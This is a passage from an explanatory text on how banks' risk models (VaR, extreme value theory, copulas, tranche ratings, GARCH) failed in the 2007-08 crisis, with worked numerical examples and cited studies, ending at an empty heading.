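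The simulated strategy's worst day was also far less than 25 standard deviations. Goldman may have held more vulnerable positions, or its estimate of the standard deviation may have been too low. Since volatile days tend to follow one another, an estimate from a calm period can be far too small for a turbulent one. If the true standard deviation in August 2007 was five times Goldman's estimate, Viniar's 25-standard-deviation moves were 5-standard-deviation moves.

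A run of extreme days should not have been unthinkable in 2007, because there had been a famous example twenty years earlier. The Dow Jones index fell 22.6% on 19 October 1987, at the end of a four-day run of losses. That one-day fall was more than 20 standard deviations if a normal day's standard deviation is about 1%. *Critical Market Crashes* lists the Dow's 14 largest drawdowns (uninterrupted runs of losses) of the twentieth century, and 9 of them lasted four days or more. Ranking runs by their total loss favours long ones, though, so this is weaker evidence of dependence between days than it seems.

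### Larger losses, but few extra exceedances

Fat tails explain little of how often banks' losses exceeded their VaR. The 99% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations under a normal distribution and 2.62 under a Student t with an α of 3. If losses follow that t distribution, a bank that assumes a normal one sets its VaR about 11% too low, and its losses exceed it on about 1.4% of days instead of 1%. During the crisis, all five banks in O'Brien and Szerszen's study had losses above their VaR on at least 2.7% of days, and most of them didn't assume a normal distribution.

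Fat tails have a greater effect on the size of losses. Expected shortfall at the 99% level is 2.67 standard deviations under the normal distribution and 4.04 under the Student t, about 50% more.

But a tail index of 3 doesn't make the largest losses in that study plausible either. Bank 2's worst loss was roughly 39 times its average crisis VaR. Under the same Student t distribution, a loss that large comes about once in 20,000 years. Losses exceeded the bank's VaR on one day in ten, but even if we treat the VaR as a one-in-ten-day loss, the worst loss comes about once in 950 years. A risk missing from the model or a delayed markdown is a more likely explanation.

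### Fitting a tail with extreme value theory

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest observations in a sample. One of its main results is that, for most common distributions, losses above a high threshold follow approximately the same family of distributions, whatever the ordinary losses look like. This family is the generalised Pareto distribution. For a threshold u, the probability that a loss already above u exceeds it by more than y is

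P(X − u > y | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

The scale β reflects the typical size of the excess, and the shape ξ describes how fat the tail is. For a power-law tail, ξ equals 1/α. A ξ of 0 gives an exponential tail, which is the limiting case for the normal distribution. A negative ξ means losses have a maximum.

To estimate VaR this way, a bank

1. chooses a threshold and keeps only the losses above it;
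2. finds the values of β and ξ that make those losses most probable;
3. uses the fitted curve to compute the loss at whatever probability it wants.

If k of n days had losses above the threshold, the VaR at confidence level p is

VaR = u + (β/ξ)·[((1 − p)·n/k)^(−ξ) − 1]

The first step is to choose a threshold high enough to exclude ordinary losses, for which the approximation is poor, but low enough to keep enough losses to estimate from.

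Suppose a bank has 1,000 days of results, and on 50 of those days it lost more than $120,000. Take β to be $50,000. The figures are invented, but they show how the answer depends on α:

| α | ξ | Loss on 1 day in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | $219,000 | $452,000 | $866,000 |
| 3 | 0.33 | $226,000 | $523,000 | $1.16 million |
| 2 | 0.50 | $244,000 | $727,000 | $2.26 million |

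The bank's records include about ten days with losses worse than the one-in-100-day loss, and the choice of the tail exponent α changes the estimate of that loss by about 11%. A one-in-10,000-day loss is expected once in forty years, but the bank has only four years of data, and the highest estimate of that loss is 2.6 times the lowest. In the far tail, each hundredfold drop in probability multiplies the loss by about 100^(1/α), which is 3.2 when α is 4 and 10 when α is 2.

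The bank can't choose confidently between these rows. With 50 losses above the threshold and a true ξ of 0.33, the standard error of the estimated ξ is about 0.19. The ξ values in the other two rows are within one standard error of the middle one. Halving the error would require four times as much data, or sixteen years of results.

Extreme value theory improves on historical simulation because it can estimate losses larger than any in the record. *Is there a “good” Measure of Market Risk during a Financial Crisis?* (2013) compares methods on data from 2008 and concludes that a generalised Pareto model would have protected banks' trading portfolios. The model it recommends is conditional, meaning it also adjusts to recent volatility, which probably explains some of the improvement.

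The claim about protection is also too strong for banks like UBS. When a bank keeps valuing super-senior tranches near face value, it has no recorded losses above the threshold to fit. More generally, extreme value theory assumes that the pattern among the largest recorded losses continues beyond them, and nobody can check this until a larger loss occurs. Researchers who apply the theory to rare failures of language models must make the same assumption.

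### How much data a risk estimate needs

Banks mostly estimated VaR from short records, and Danielsson and Zhou tested how much error this causes by itself. They drew random losses from a distribution whose VaR they knew, estimated VaR by historical simulation, and repeated this ten million times for each case. They then recorded the range that contained the middle 99% of the estimates. The article in which Danielsson and Zhou summarise the results gives these ranges for a Student t with an α of 3, scaled so that the correct answer is 100:

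| Data used | 99% VaR | 99% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| About one year | 64 to 216 | 48 to 272 |
| Four years | 76 to 143 | 65 to 187 |

This was close to a best case. Each day was independent of the last, and the distribution never changed. Real banks have neither advantage.

The errors are so large because the estimate depends only on the most extreme days. For a long record, the relative standard error of a VaR estimate is roughly 1/(α√k), where k is the number of days beyond the VaR. A record of 1,000 days has about ten such days, so with an α of 3 the standard error is about 11%. A record of 250 days has only two or three, and the formula is no longer reliable. Danielsson and Zhou found that estimates need about fifty years of daily data to behave as the formula predicts. Even with ten years, the range for VaR was 84 to 123.

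An estimate of 64 would be dangerous because losses would exceed it on about 3% of days, roughly the rate at some of O'Brien and Szerszen's banks during the crisis. But only about one sample in 200 gives an estimate that low, so sampling error is a poor explanation for exceedance rates that were too high at all five banks. Sampling error is a much better argument for the Basle Committee's multiplier, since tripling an estimate of 64 gives 192, well above the true VaR of 100. Banks that said their models were too precise to need a multiplier were wrong, at least if they had only a year or so of data.

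Danielsson and Zhou go further and call estimates from such short records virtually indistinguishable from random noise. This is an exaggeration. A range of 64 to 216 is narrow enough to distinguish a portfolio with a VaR of $10 million from one with a VaR of $100 million. It is much too wide to say which of two similar banks is riskier, or whether a bank's risk has risen by a fifth since last year. (It also leaves room for a bank to report a low figure on purpose.)

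Estimates based on actual share prices vary less. When Danielsson and Zhou resampled the records of US stocks from 1926 to 2014, the average range for samples of 300 days was 65% to 149% of the original estimate. For samples of 5,000 days, or twenty years, it was 84% to 120%. The lower limits are close to those in the simulations, but the upper limit for 300 days is much lower. This may be partly because resampling only reuses losses that already happened, so it misses the uncertainty about larger ones.

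Danielsson and Zhou also conclude that VaR is the better measure in practice, because expected shortfall is harder to estimate. The table supports this when both measures use the 99% level. But the Basel proposals paired a 99% VaR with a 97.5% expected shortfall, which averages over more days, and at those levels the two were about equally hard to estimate. With an α of 3 and 300 days of data, estimates of VaR ranged from 65% to 216% of the true value, and estimates of expected shortfall from 60% to 214%. With an α of 4, expected shortfall had the slightly narrower range.

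They propose reducing the error by estimating a milder loss, such as the one exceeded on one day in ten, and scaling it up. In their simulations with 300 days of data and an α of 2.5, estimates of the one-in-ten loss ranged from 76% to 134% of the true value, against 61% to 246% for the one-in-a-hundred loss. Under a power law, the bank would multiply the one-in-ten loss by 10^(1/α), or about 2.15 if α is 3, to get the one-in-a-hundred loss. But one day in ten is not far enough into the tail for the power law to be accurate. For the Student t with an α of 3, the correct multiple is 2.77, so the bank would set VaR about 22% too low. Starting further out in the tail reduces this bias but leaves fewer days to estimate from.

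## Tail dependence between losses

A tail index describes a single series of losses, but UBS's largest losses came from securities that would lose money only if a great many mortgages defaulted together. Studying one mortgage at a time reveals little about how often that happens. Correlation is the usual measure of how things move together, but it doesn't determine how often extreme losses occur together.

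*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) gives an example with three bonds, each of which pays $1 or nothing and has a 10% probability of default. A company holds all three and issues a junior, a middle and a senior claim of $1 each. The junior claim fails if any bond defaults, the middle one if at least two do, and the senior one only if all three do. If the defaults are independent, the senior claim has a 0.1% probability of failing.

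Zero correlation between defaults does not guarantee that figure. If every pair of bonds has a default correlation of zero, both bonds in a pair default 1% of the time. All three default together 0.1% of the time if they are independent, but that rate could also be zero, or as high as 1% if two bonds never default without the third. With the same default probabilities and correlations, the senior claim could therefore be completely safe or ten times as risky as the calculation suggests.

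Correlation works better when losses follow a joint normal distribution, because it then fully describes how they move together. Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann, in *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (2010), call it a natural measure for normal distributions and the wider elliptical family, but argue that risk managers need to look beyond it. Their chapter first appeared in print in 2002, well before the crisis.

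### Copulas and the tail dependence coefficient

The correlation between two losses depends partly on how each loss behaves alone. A copula leaves that out. To obtain one, replace each loss by its rank, so that a loss larger than 97% of those in its series becomes 0.97. The joint distribution of the ranks is the copula. In the 1950s the mathematician Abe Sklar showed that any joint distribution splits up in this way:

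P(X ≤ x, Y ≤ y) = C(F(x), G(y))

Here F and G are the distribution functions of the losses X and Y, and C is the copula. A modeller can give each loss a fat tail and decide separately how the losses depend on each other.

The tail dependence coefficient measures how often extremes coincide:

λ = limit, as q falls to 0, of P(Y is in its worst fraction q | X is in its worst fraction q)

If λ is 0.25, a rare loss on X has about a one-in-four chance of coinciding with an equally rare loss on Y, however rare the losses are. If λ is 0, that chance falls toward zero as the losses get rarer.

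The Gaussian copula is the copula of jointly normal variables, and its λ is 0 for every correlation ρ below 1. To see why, suppose X and Y are standard normal and X takes a large value x. Y then has an average of ρx and a standard deviation of √(1−ρ²). To be as extreme as X, it must exceed that average by (1−ρ)x, or

x·√((1−ρ)/(1+ρ)) standard deviations

This number grows without limit as x grows, so the probability falls to zero. A higher correlation only slows the fall.

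The Student t copula behaves differently. One way to produce jointly t-distributed returns is to draw a pair of correlated normal values and multiply both by the same random factor. On most days the factor is modest. Occasionally it is very large, and then both returns tend to be large, much as when a burst of volatility hits a whole market. With ν degrees of freedom,

λ = 2·T(−√((ν+1)(1−ρ)/(1+ρ)))

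where T is the distribution function of a Student t with ν+1 degrees of freedom. If ρ is 0.5 and ν is 4, the term in brackets is −1.29, T is 0.127 and λ is about 0.25. Even if ρ is 0, λ is about 0.08, because the two returns still share the random factor.

For each of the two copulas, the table shows the chance that one return is among its worst outcomes when another return is among its own. The correlation is 0.5 in both cases.

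| Worst outcomes considered | Independent returns | Gaussian copula | Student t copula, ν = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 24% | 34% |
| 1% | 1% | 13% | 29% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 5.4% | 26% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 2.3% | 26% |
| Limit (λ) | 0% | 0% | 25% |

Losses can still be dependent when λ is zero. At the 1% level, the Gaussian copula makes joint losses 13 times as common as independence would. The gap between the Gaussian and t copulas widens for more extreme losses. Two one-in-1,000-day losses would fall on the same day about once in 74 years under the Gaussian copula and once in 15 years under the t copula.

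Market returns usually show some tail dependence, and the t copula tends to fit them better than the Gaussian copula does. But a single bank would struggle to establish this from its own records. In 1,000 days of data, each of two returns has ten days in its worst 1%. On average, 1.3 of those days coincide under the Gaussian copula and 2.9 under the t copula, so a bank that counted two could not tell which copula was right.

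### How many loans default together

In *The Formula That Killed Wall Street*, MacKenzie and Spears (2013) trace the standard model of loan pools to Oldrich Vasicek, a probability theorist who developed it between 1987 and 1991. He had joined Diversified Corporate Loans, which tried and failed to persuade banks to swap some of their loans for shares in a much larger pool. To set the terms, the firm needed to know how likely multiple defaults were. Vasicek had almost no data on this, so he borrowed the normal distribution from the standard models of financial economics.

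In its simplest form, the pool contains a very large number of equal loans, each with the same default probability p. The value of borrower i's assets depends on the state of the economy, M, and on the borrower's own luck, Zᵢ:

Aᵢ = √ρ·M + √(1−ρ)·Zᵢ

M and all the Zᵢ are independent standard normal variables, so the asset values of any two borrowers have correlation ρ, called the asset correlation. Borrower i defaults if Aᵢ is below Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function Φ.

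Now fix the state of the economy at M = m. Each borrower defaults with probability

p(m) = Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ·m)/√(1−ρ))

With M fixed, only individual luck remains, and it averages out over a very large pool. The share of loans that default is therefore p(m) itself. More than a share x default whenever M is below the value at which p(m) equals x. Solving for that value gives

P(share of defaults > x) = Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √(1−ρ)·Φ⁻¹(x))/√ρ)

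Take a default probability of 5% and ask how often more than 20% of the loans default. Φ⁻¹(0.05) is −1.645 and Φ⁻¹(0.20) is −0.842. With an asset correlation of 0.05,

(−1.645 + 0.975 × 0.842)/0.224 = −3.69

and the probability is about 1 in 8,800. With an asset correlation of 0.30,

(−1.645 + 0.837 × 0.842)/0.548 = −1.72

and it is about 1 in 23. The average share of defaults is 5% in both cases. MacKenzie and Spears plot the same effect for loans with a 2% default probability. If the correlation is 0.01, losses cluster tightly around 2%. If it is 0.99, they are nearly always close to zero but occasionally almost total, because the pool has begun to behave like a single loan.

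An error in the default probability can matter as much as an error in the correlation. The table gives the chance that more than 20% of the loans default.

| Asset correlation | p = 5% | p = 7.5% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 in 8,800 | 1 in 360 | 1 in 51 |
| 0.10 | 1 in 270 | 1 in 47 | 1 in 16 |
| 0.20 | 1 in 43 | 1 in 16 | 1 in 8 |
| 0.30 | 1 in 23 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 7 |

An investor who sees 20% of a pool default cannot tell from that pool alone which input was wrong. The loans may have been worse than expected, or as good as expected but more closely linked. Lenders had also lowered their standards for subprime mortgages in the years before the crisis, so both explanations are plausible.

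### Tranches built from tranches

This sensitivity is a problem when rating securitised loans. A tranche that loses money only when more than 20% of loans default would look extremely safe under the assumptions in the top left corner of the table and quite risky under those in the bottom left.

Coval and colleagues simulated the effect over two rounds of securitisation. They first created 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, in which case investors recovered half its face value. Each pool's junior tranche took the first 6% of losses, its middle tranche the next 6%, and its senior tranche the rest. The middle tranche qualified for the lowest investment-grade rating and the senior tranche, 88% of the pool, for AAA. In the second round, they pooled the 40 middle tranches and divided the new pool in the same way. Its middle and senior tranches both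 qualified for AAA, although they were backed entirely by tranches that had only just qualified as investment grade.

They then changed one input at a time and rated the tranches again:

| Change to the inputs | First-round senior tranche | Second-round middle tranche |
|---|---|---|
| None | AAA | AAA |
| Default probability from 5% to 7.5% | AAA | BBB range |
| Default probability from 5% to 10% | A range | too low to rate |
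| Default correlation from 0.20 to 0.40 | A range | B range |
| Default correlation from 0.20 to 0.60 | BBB range | C |

(A correlation of 0.20 in this simulation has about the same effect as an asset correlation of 0.04 in the loan-pool formula, so the two scales are not comparable.)

Doubling the default probability reduced the expected payoff of the first-round senior tranche by only 0.01%, although its rating fell. The same change halved the expected payoff of the second-round middle tranche. A middle tranche is fragile because it covers a narrow band of losses. It pays in full until losses reach 6% of the pool and pays nothing once they reach 12%, so a small change in the pool's losses can greatly change its payoff. The second round adds another set of narrow bands, which increases this sensitivity.

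The simulation understates the risk of the second-round tranches because Coval and colleagues assumed that defaults in different pools were independent, whereas a nationwide fall in house prices affects all mortgage pools. If every pool is instead very large and depends on the same M, all 40 middle tranches lose the same amount at the same time, and holding 40 of them offers no more protection than holding one. By the loan-pool formula, even the second-round senior tranche, the safest of all, would then lose money with a probability of about 1 in 180 at an asset correlation of 0.05, and about 1 in 11 at 0.30. By comparison, bonds that Fitch rated AAA had historically defaulted at 0.02% a year, or about 1 in 1,000 over five years.

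A common factor this strong is the opposite extreme, and the actual dependence between losses lay somewhere in between. Its strength mattered a great deal by 2006, because CDOs backed by other structured securities had grown from 2.6% of securitisations by value in 1998 to 55%, according to Moody's figures that Coval and colleagues cite. UBS's super-senior tranches were also backed by other structured securities. An index of BBB-rated subprime mortgage securities, the kind of asset that went into many CDOs, fell from a high of 98.35 to about 5 by August 2008.

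Coval and colleagues also object to rating these tranches on the same scale as corporate bonds. A rating reflects how likely a security is to default, or how much it should lose on average, but not the economic conditions in which the loss would come. Companies often fail for reasons of their own, but those risks average out in a large pool and leave only the common factor, so a senior tranche loses money almost only in severe downturns. Holding one is like selling insurance against a recession. Senior tranches from fifty different pools would therefore tend to fail in the same months as one another and as much of a bank's other business, even though the bank might seem well diversified in a VaR calculation.

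### Did a formula cause the crisis?

In February 2009 *Wired* published "Recipe for Disaster: The Formula That Killed Wall Street", by the journalist Felix Salmon. The formula was the Gaussian copula, which Salmon credited to David X. Li, who had worked as a modeller at Canadian banks. Salmon (2009) predicted that it would "go down in history as instrumental in causing" the losses of the crisis. He added that bankers had largely ignored warnings about its limits because it was making so many people so much money.

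Li's own contribution was to add the timing of each default to existing models. Vasicek's model gave the share of loans that would default within one fixed period, but not when each would default. JP Morgan's CreditMetrics, a widely used system from 1997, had the same limitation. It dropped Vasicek's assumption of identical loans and used computer simulation instead of a formula, but it kept the normal distribution. Li found a method for modelling timing in actuarial science. Insurers that sell annuities to married couples need to know how long both spouses will live, and the death of one raises the other's risk of dying, an effect known as broken heart syndrome. Jed Frees, Jacques Carriere and Emiliano Valdez had used copulas to model this effect and found that it lowered the value of a joint annuity by about 5%. Li, who had taught with Carriere, applied the same method to company defaults.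 He discussed several copulas, but the Gaussian one linked his work to CreditMetrics, which banks already used.

MacKenzie and Spears accept that the Gaussian copula played a part in the crisis but think Salmon's argument needs qualification. They interviewed 114 people in and around the market for credit derivatives, including 29 modellers, and corresponded with Li. They acknowledge that people interviewed after a disaster have reason to shift the blame, but they did 29 of the interviews before the summer of 2007. In their history, the Gaussian copula was a family of models that many people built up over more than a decade. Rating agencies and banks' derivatives departments used it in different ways. Derivatives modellers preferred to price a product by working out the cost of hedging it, and Gaussian copula models never fully met that standard. But banks needed a way to value CDOs and initially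 had nothing better. In *Quants, Models, and the Blame Game*, O'Neil (2012) praised MacKenzie and Spears for drawing attention to the pressures on modellers inside banks, which she thought few people noticed.

The mathematics partly supports both sides. In the pool with a 5% default probability and an asset correlation of 0.05, the chance that more than 20% of the loans default is 1 in 8,800 under a Gaussian copula. It rises to about 1 in 21 under a Student t copula with four degrees of freedom. This appears to be strong evidence against the Gaussian copula.

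But changing the copula also changes how often any two loans both default, from 0.31% of the time under the Gaussian copula to 0.72% under the t copula. A modeller with reliable records of joint defaults would have noticed the difference and raised the Gaussian copula's asset correlation to about 0.30 to match them. It would then have given 1 in 23, almost the same as the t copula. For losses of this size, the Gaussian copula's zero tail dependence does little harm if the correlation is right.

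Modellers lacked reliable default records for estimating correlations. MacKenzie and Spears report that estimating them was still tricky twenty years after Vasicek began his work. Large-scale subprime lending was also new, so it had a short default history. Anyone who took an asset correlation from another source, such as share prices, and put it into a Gaussian copula could have badly underestimated the risk. Modellers rarely had much evidence on defaults, and the copula mattered most when they had the least.

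Still, it goes too far to say that Li's formula caused the crisis. The formula did not require a low correlation, and a higher default probability would have produced large losses under any copula. The formula could affect UBS without appearing in the bank's own risk system, because UBS trusted the AAA ratings that agencies gave to CDOs. Fitch, Moody's and Standard & Poor's all used versions of the copula model to produce those ratings. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission adds that the agencies had not allowed for how sensitive CDOs were to defaults. Anyone who accepted the ratings therefore also accepted an estimate of joint defaults, probably without seeing the correlation behind it.

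### Insurance that fails along with the asset

A hedge can have the same problem as a pool of loans. UBS hedged some of its CDO tranches with monolines, insurers that specialise in guaranteeing bonds. In a negative basis trade, a bank holds a bond, pays an insurer to cover the risk of default, and keeps the interest left after the premium and funding costs. If the insurer is sure to pay, the bank earns a small profit at almost no risk.

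Wrong-way risk is the risk that protection fails because of the event it was meant to cover. The monoline insurers had guaranteed many mortgage securities. If the housing market fell far enough for one bank to claim, other banks would probably claim too, and the insurers might not have enough capital to pay everyone. UBS's protection therefore became less reliable as the tranches fell in value and the bank needed it more.

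Suppose that a tranche has a 2% chance of a heavy loss and its insurer has a 2% chance of failing. If the two events are independent, they coincide 0.04% of the time, or once in 2,500 cases. The insurance has reduced the bank's risk by a factor of 50. If instead the insurer fails in half of the cases in which the tranche suffers a heavy loss, they coincide 1% of the time, and the insurance has only halved the risk. The insurer's own chance of failure is 2% in both cases, so a rating of the insurer alone would not reveal the difference. (The same arithmetic applies to any backup, including an AI safeguard that shares a weakness with the system it protects.)

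According to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, UBS significantly underestimated the risk that its monoline insurers would not pay. This was because the bank judged them mainly by its internal ratings, did not properly assess how concentrated their risks were, and did not allow for an insurer becoming more likely to default as the CDOs it has insured lose value. Spreading the protection over several monolines would not have helped much if they had all guaranteed similar securities.

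A bank that insured a bond could have recognized without a copula that the insurer might default along with the bond. It only had to ask what else would have gone wrong by the time it needed to make a claim. An analyst using a probability model can easily skip that question by multiplying separate default probabilities for the bond and the insurer, which treats the defaults as independent.

### VaR when other banks are in trouble

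Banks can also fail together, and ordinary VaR does not measure this risk because it treats each bank separately. Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier proposed CoVaR in 2008 to measure it. CoVaR is the VaR of one institution given that another is in distress, which usually means that the other has lost an amount equal to its own VaR.

Haldane used their method to estimate the risk facing UK banks when other institutions were under stress. The median VaR rose by around 40%, and some banks' VaR almost doubled. He calculated these figures from the returns on banks' shares, not from their trading portfolios, so the figures do not show how wrong the banks' own VaR forecasts were. He also used a 90% confidence level, much less extreme than the 99% regulators required.

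An increase of 40% also doesn't require any tail dependence. If two banks' returns are jointly normal with a correlation of ρ, and one bank's loss equals its VaR, the other bank's VaR at the same confidence level is its usual VaR multiplied by

ρ + √(1−ρ²)

The multiple is 1.37 for a correlation of 0.5 and never exceeds 1.41, whatever the correlation. Ordinary correlation could therefore account for almost all of Haldane's median, but not for banks whose VaR nearly doubled, at least when one other bank is exactly at its VaR. More severe stress, or stress at several banks together, could raise the multiple further even under a normal distribution.

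Haldane also observes that correlations between assets move towards one in times of stress. Some of this increase is a measurement effect. Suppose two returns are jointly normal and always have a correlation of 0.5. If an analyst selects days on which the first return's standard deviation is twice its usual value, the correlation on those days will be about 0.76, although the relationship between the returns has not changed. Other increases are real, for example when forced selling pushes down the prices of unrelated assets together. Either way, the diversification a bank counts on in its VaR will be smaller on bad days than an average correlation suggests.

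CoVaR shows that institutions tend to get into difficulty together, but not why. They may own the same assets, owe each other money or depend on the same lenders. Haldane notes that working out all the consequences of Lehman Brothers' failure would have required a map of the whole financial network, which not even the authorities had. Share prices offer a shortcut because they reflect investors' views about these links, but only to the extent that investors know about them. An estimate of CoVaR also depends heavily on periods when several banks did badly at once, and there were very few of these in the decade before 2007.

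## Past data from a different regime

VaR, a fitted tail and an estimated correlation all use past losses to predict future ones. They work only if the process that produced the past data will also produce the next loss. Statisticians call this property stationarity. A series is stationary if runs of observations of the same length have the same joint distribution no matter when they start, so that results from 2003 and 2007 are samples from the same distribution.

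Historical simulation makes an even stronger assumption, that tomorrow is a random draw from the days in its window, whatever happened today. This assumption fails when volatility rises and falls over time, because tomorrow then resembles last week more than it resembles an average day. It also fails when the process itself changes, for example because lenders start to make a different kind of loan. Strictly speaking, only a change in the process violates stationarity, since volatility that keeps returning to the same long-run level has the same distribution in every year. The difference matters in practice because a bank can model changing volatility with data it already has, but after a change in the process it may have no relevant data.

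### Volatility that clusters

The standard model of changing volatility is GARCH, short for generalised autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity. Its simplest version, GARCH(1,1), forecasts the variance of each day's result from the day before:

σ²ₜ = b₀ + b₁·σ²ₜ₋₁ + b₂·ε²ₜ₋₁

Here σₜ is the forecast standard deviation for day t, and εₜ₋₁ is the previous day's surprise, the gap between the actual result and the expected one. The coefficient b₂ sets how strongly a surprise raises the forecast, and b₁ sets how slowly the effect fades. If b₁ and b₂ add up to less than 1, the variance tends to return to a long-run level of b₀/(1 − b₁ − b₂).

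Take the portfolio of shares and bonds from the first section, with a long-run standard deviation of $80,000 a day. Let b₁ be 0.90 and b₂ be 0.08, which are realistic values for daily returns, so that b₀ is 2% of the long-run variance. After a calm period, the portfolio loses $400,000 in one day, or five standard deviations. As a multiple of the long-run variance, the forecast for the next day is

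0.02 + 0.90 × 1 + 0.08 × 5² = 2.92

The standard deviation rises to √2.92 × $80,000, or about $137,000, and the 99% VaR rises from $186,000 to $318,000. If the following days are as volatile as the model predicts, the excess variance shrinks by 2% a day and halves in 34 trading days.

In a historical simulation with a window of 500 days, or about two years, VaR was the sixth-worst loss, $204,000. When the same new loss is added, it becomes the worst in the window. The old fifth-worst loss becomes the sixth-worst, so VaR rises to $228,000. A loss of $4 million would have had the same effect. The table assumes that similar losses replace the other large ones as they leave the window.

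| Trading days after the loss | GARCH VaR | Historical simulation VaR |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loss | $186,000 | $204,000 |
| 1 | $318,000 | $228,000 |
| 21 | $281,000 | $228,000 |
| 100 | $209,000 | $228,000 |
| 500 | $186,000 | $228,000 |
| 501 | $186,000 | $204,000 |

On day 501 the historical VaR falls by $24,000 because an old loss has left the window, although nothing has happened in the market.

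A lasting rise in volatility is more dangerous than a single shock. Suppose that results are normally distributed and that their standard deviation doubles overnight and stays there. Leaving out sampling error, a historical simulation with a 500-day window would adjust as follows:

| Time since volatility doubled | VaR as a share of the correct figure | Days with a loss beyond VaR |
|---|---|---|
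| First day | 50% | 12% |
| 1 month | 54% | 10% |
| 6 months | 76% | 4% |
| 1 year | 88% | 2% |
| 2 years | 100% | 1% |

Over the first year, losses would exceed VaR on about 5% of days, mostly in the early months. Fat tails alone raised the rate only to about 1.4%, so changing volatility much better explains the rates of 3% to 5% at most of the banks in O'Brien and Szerszen's study. Actual volatility rose even more. At banks 1 and 3, the standard deviation of daily results roughly tripled in the crisis, although their VaR had been too high beforehand, which absorbed some of the increase. Many banks were also slow to add new market data, with an average delay of about a month.

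The GARCH forecast would reach almost 90% of the correct figure within a month of the doubling. It would then level off at about 92%, because b₀ would still reflect the old long-run variance. Losses would exceed VaR on about 2% of days from then until the bank re-estimated the equation.

### How GARCH did in the crisis

O'Brien and Szerszen found much the same pattern in real data. They fitted a GARCH(1,1) model to each bank's daily trading results over the previous two years and computed a VaR from it. Before the crisis, losses exceeded this VaR on 0.9% of days on average, very close to the intended 1%. During the crisis, they exceeded it too often at every bank. The rate was far lower than for the banks' own VaR at banks 2 and 4, but only slightly lower at banks 1, 3 and 5. Exceedances of the GARCH VaR showed little sign of clustering. A historical simulation based on the same trading results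 had clusters at all five banks, and shortening its window from two years to one didn't remove them.

This comparison makes GARCH look slightly better than it should in the calm years, because a model fitted to the trading results automatically accounts for the fees in them. But the fees can't explain why GARCH had fewer clusters in the crisis, since the historical simulation used the same results.

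GARCH had a different weakness in the crisis. It overreacted to single large losses. The equation squares each surprise, so one very large loss raises the forecast for weeks, even if the following days are quiet. As a result, GARCH VaR mostly predicted the size of the next day's gain or loss less well than the banks' own VaR did. O'Brien and Szerszen also tried three versions with fatter tails. These reduced exceedances somewhat at banks 1, 3 and 5 but did worse than the normal-distribution version at banks 2 and 4, where the largest losses occurred.

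Banks also had a practical reason not to rely on GARCH alone. A GARCH model of a bank's total profit or loss can show that risk has risen, but not which positions raised it. To find out, the bank would have to model the changing volatility of several thousand prices and rates, and how they move together.

GARCH, like a backtest, misses losses that a bank has not yet recorded. Its coefficients also come from past data, so it describes how volatility used to behave.

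### The Golden Decade

Haldane called 1998 to 2007 the "Golden Decade", a period of steady growth and rising bank shares. He compared UK data from those years with longer records. Most of these start in 1857, but those for shares and bond yields go back to around 1700.

| UK series | Standard deviation, Golden Decade | Standard deviation, long run |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth (% a year) | 0.6 | 2.7 |
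| Unemployment rate (%) | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| Inflation (% a year) | 0.9 | 5.9 |
| Earnings growth (% a year) | 0.5 | 6.4 |
| Share prices (% a month) | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Bond yields (hundredths of a percentage point a month) | 18.5 | 18.4 |

The standard deviation of GDP growth was about four times higher over the long run, and the standard deviation of earnings growth was about twelve times higher. This affected the stress tests in which the UK's Financial Services Authority required banks to simulate a once-in-25-years downturn. The worst result for GDP growth in the 25 years before 2007 was −1.4%, but the average 1-in-25-year result over the full record was −3.8%. In 2009, UK GDP fell by more than 4%.

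The table seems to contain two different problems, although Haldane describes all of this as a problem of small samples. If yearly GDP growth were independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2.7, the chance of a decade as calm as this one would be less than 1 in 10,000. Haldane picked the decade because it was calm, but that isn't enough to explain such a low probability. The economy probably did behave differently in those years, and the mistake was to assume that this would continue.

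Share prices, by contrast, had the same standard deviation in both periods. Only the tails differed, as we would expect from a fat-tailed distribution in any decade without a crash. Haldane calculates that someone who used data from the Golden Decade in 2007 to price insurance against share prices falling by half would have charged only about a tenth of what the long-run record implied. More data would have corrected that price, but for GDP, more data only helps someone who already accepts that the old regime might return.

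Haldane thinks disaster myopia, the psychological tendency to underestimate the probability of rare disasters, made this hard to accept. People judge an event less likely the longer ago it last occurred, and once it seems unlikely enough, they treat its probability as zero. A short data window has the same effect because it leaves out older disasters. Haldane counts three systemic crises before his speech, in October 1987, August 1998 and from 2007, roughly a decade apart. A bank using a window of five years or less would have dropped each crisis from its data well before the next one began.

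Haldane also reports a less innocent explanation, involving incentives that better statistics would not have changed. Some years before the crisis, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority asked banks what stresses they tested for, and the stresses were surprisingly mild. One banker explained that nobody had any reason to run a severe test, because in a shock that bad, the staff would lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the authorities would have to rescue the bank anyway.

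### House prices that had only risen

UBS's five-year data window was short and covered a calm period. *UBS report lists failures in risk management* describes it as a period of "relatively positive growth".

A window several times as long might not have been enough. US house prices had fallen sharply in some regions in earlier decades, but there had been no large nationwide fall since the Great Depression, and modern mortgage records don't go back that far. Analysts could use these records to estimate how many borrowers default when prices fall in Texas or California, but not when prices fall almost everywhere. The rating agencies therefore had to make an assumption about national house prices, and they treated a large fall as very unlikely.

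Mortgages changed as well as house prices. UBS analysts gave investors a presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?", which suggests they thought the year a lender made a loan mattered. Yet the Swiss Federal Banking Commission found that the bank's risk systems held too little information about the age of the mortgages behind its securities. Without that information, a bank can't easily tell whether recent loans are worse than older ones that look the same.

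### What lenders stopped checking

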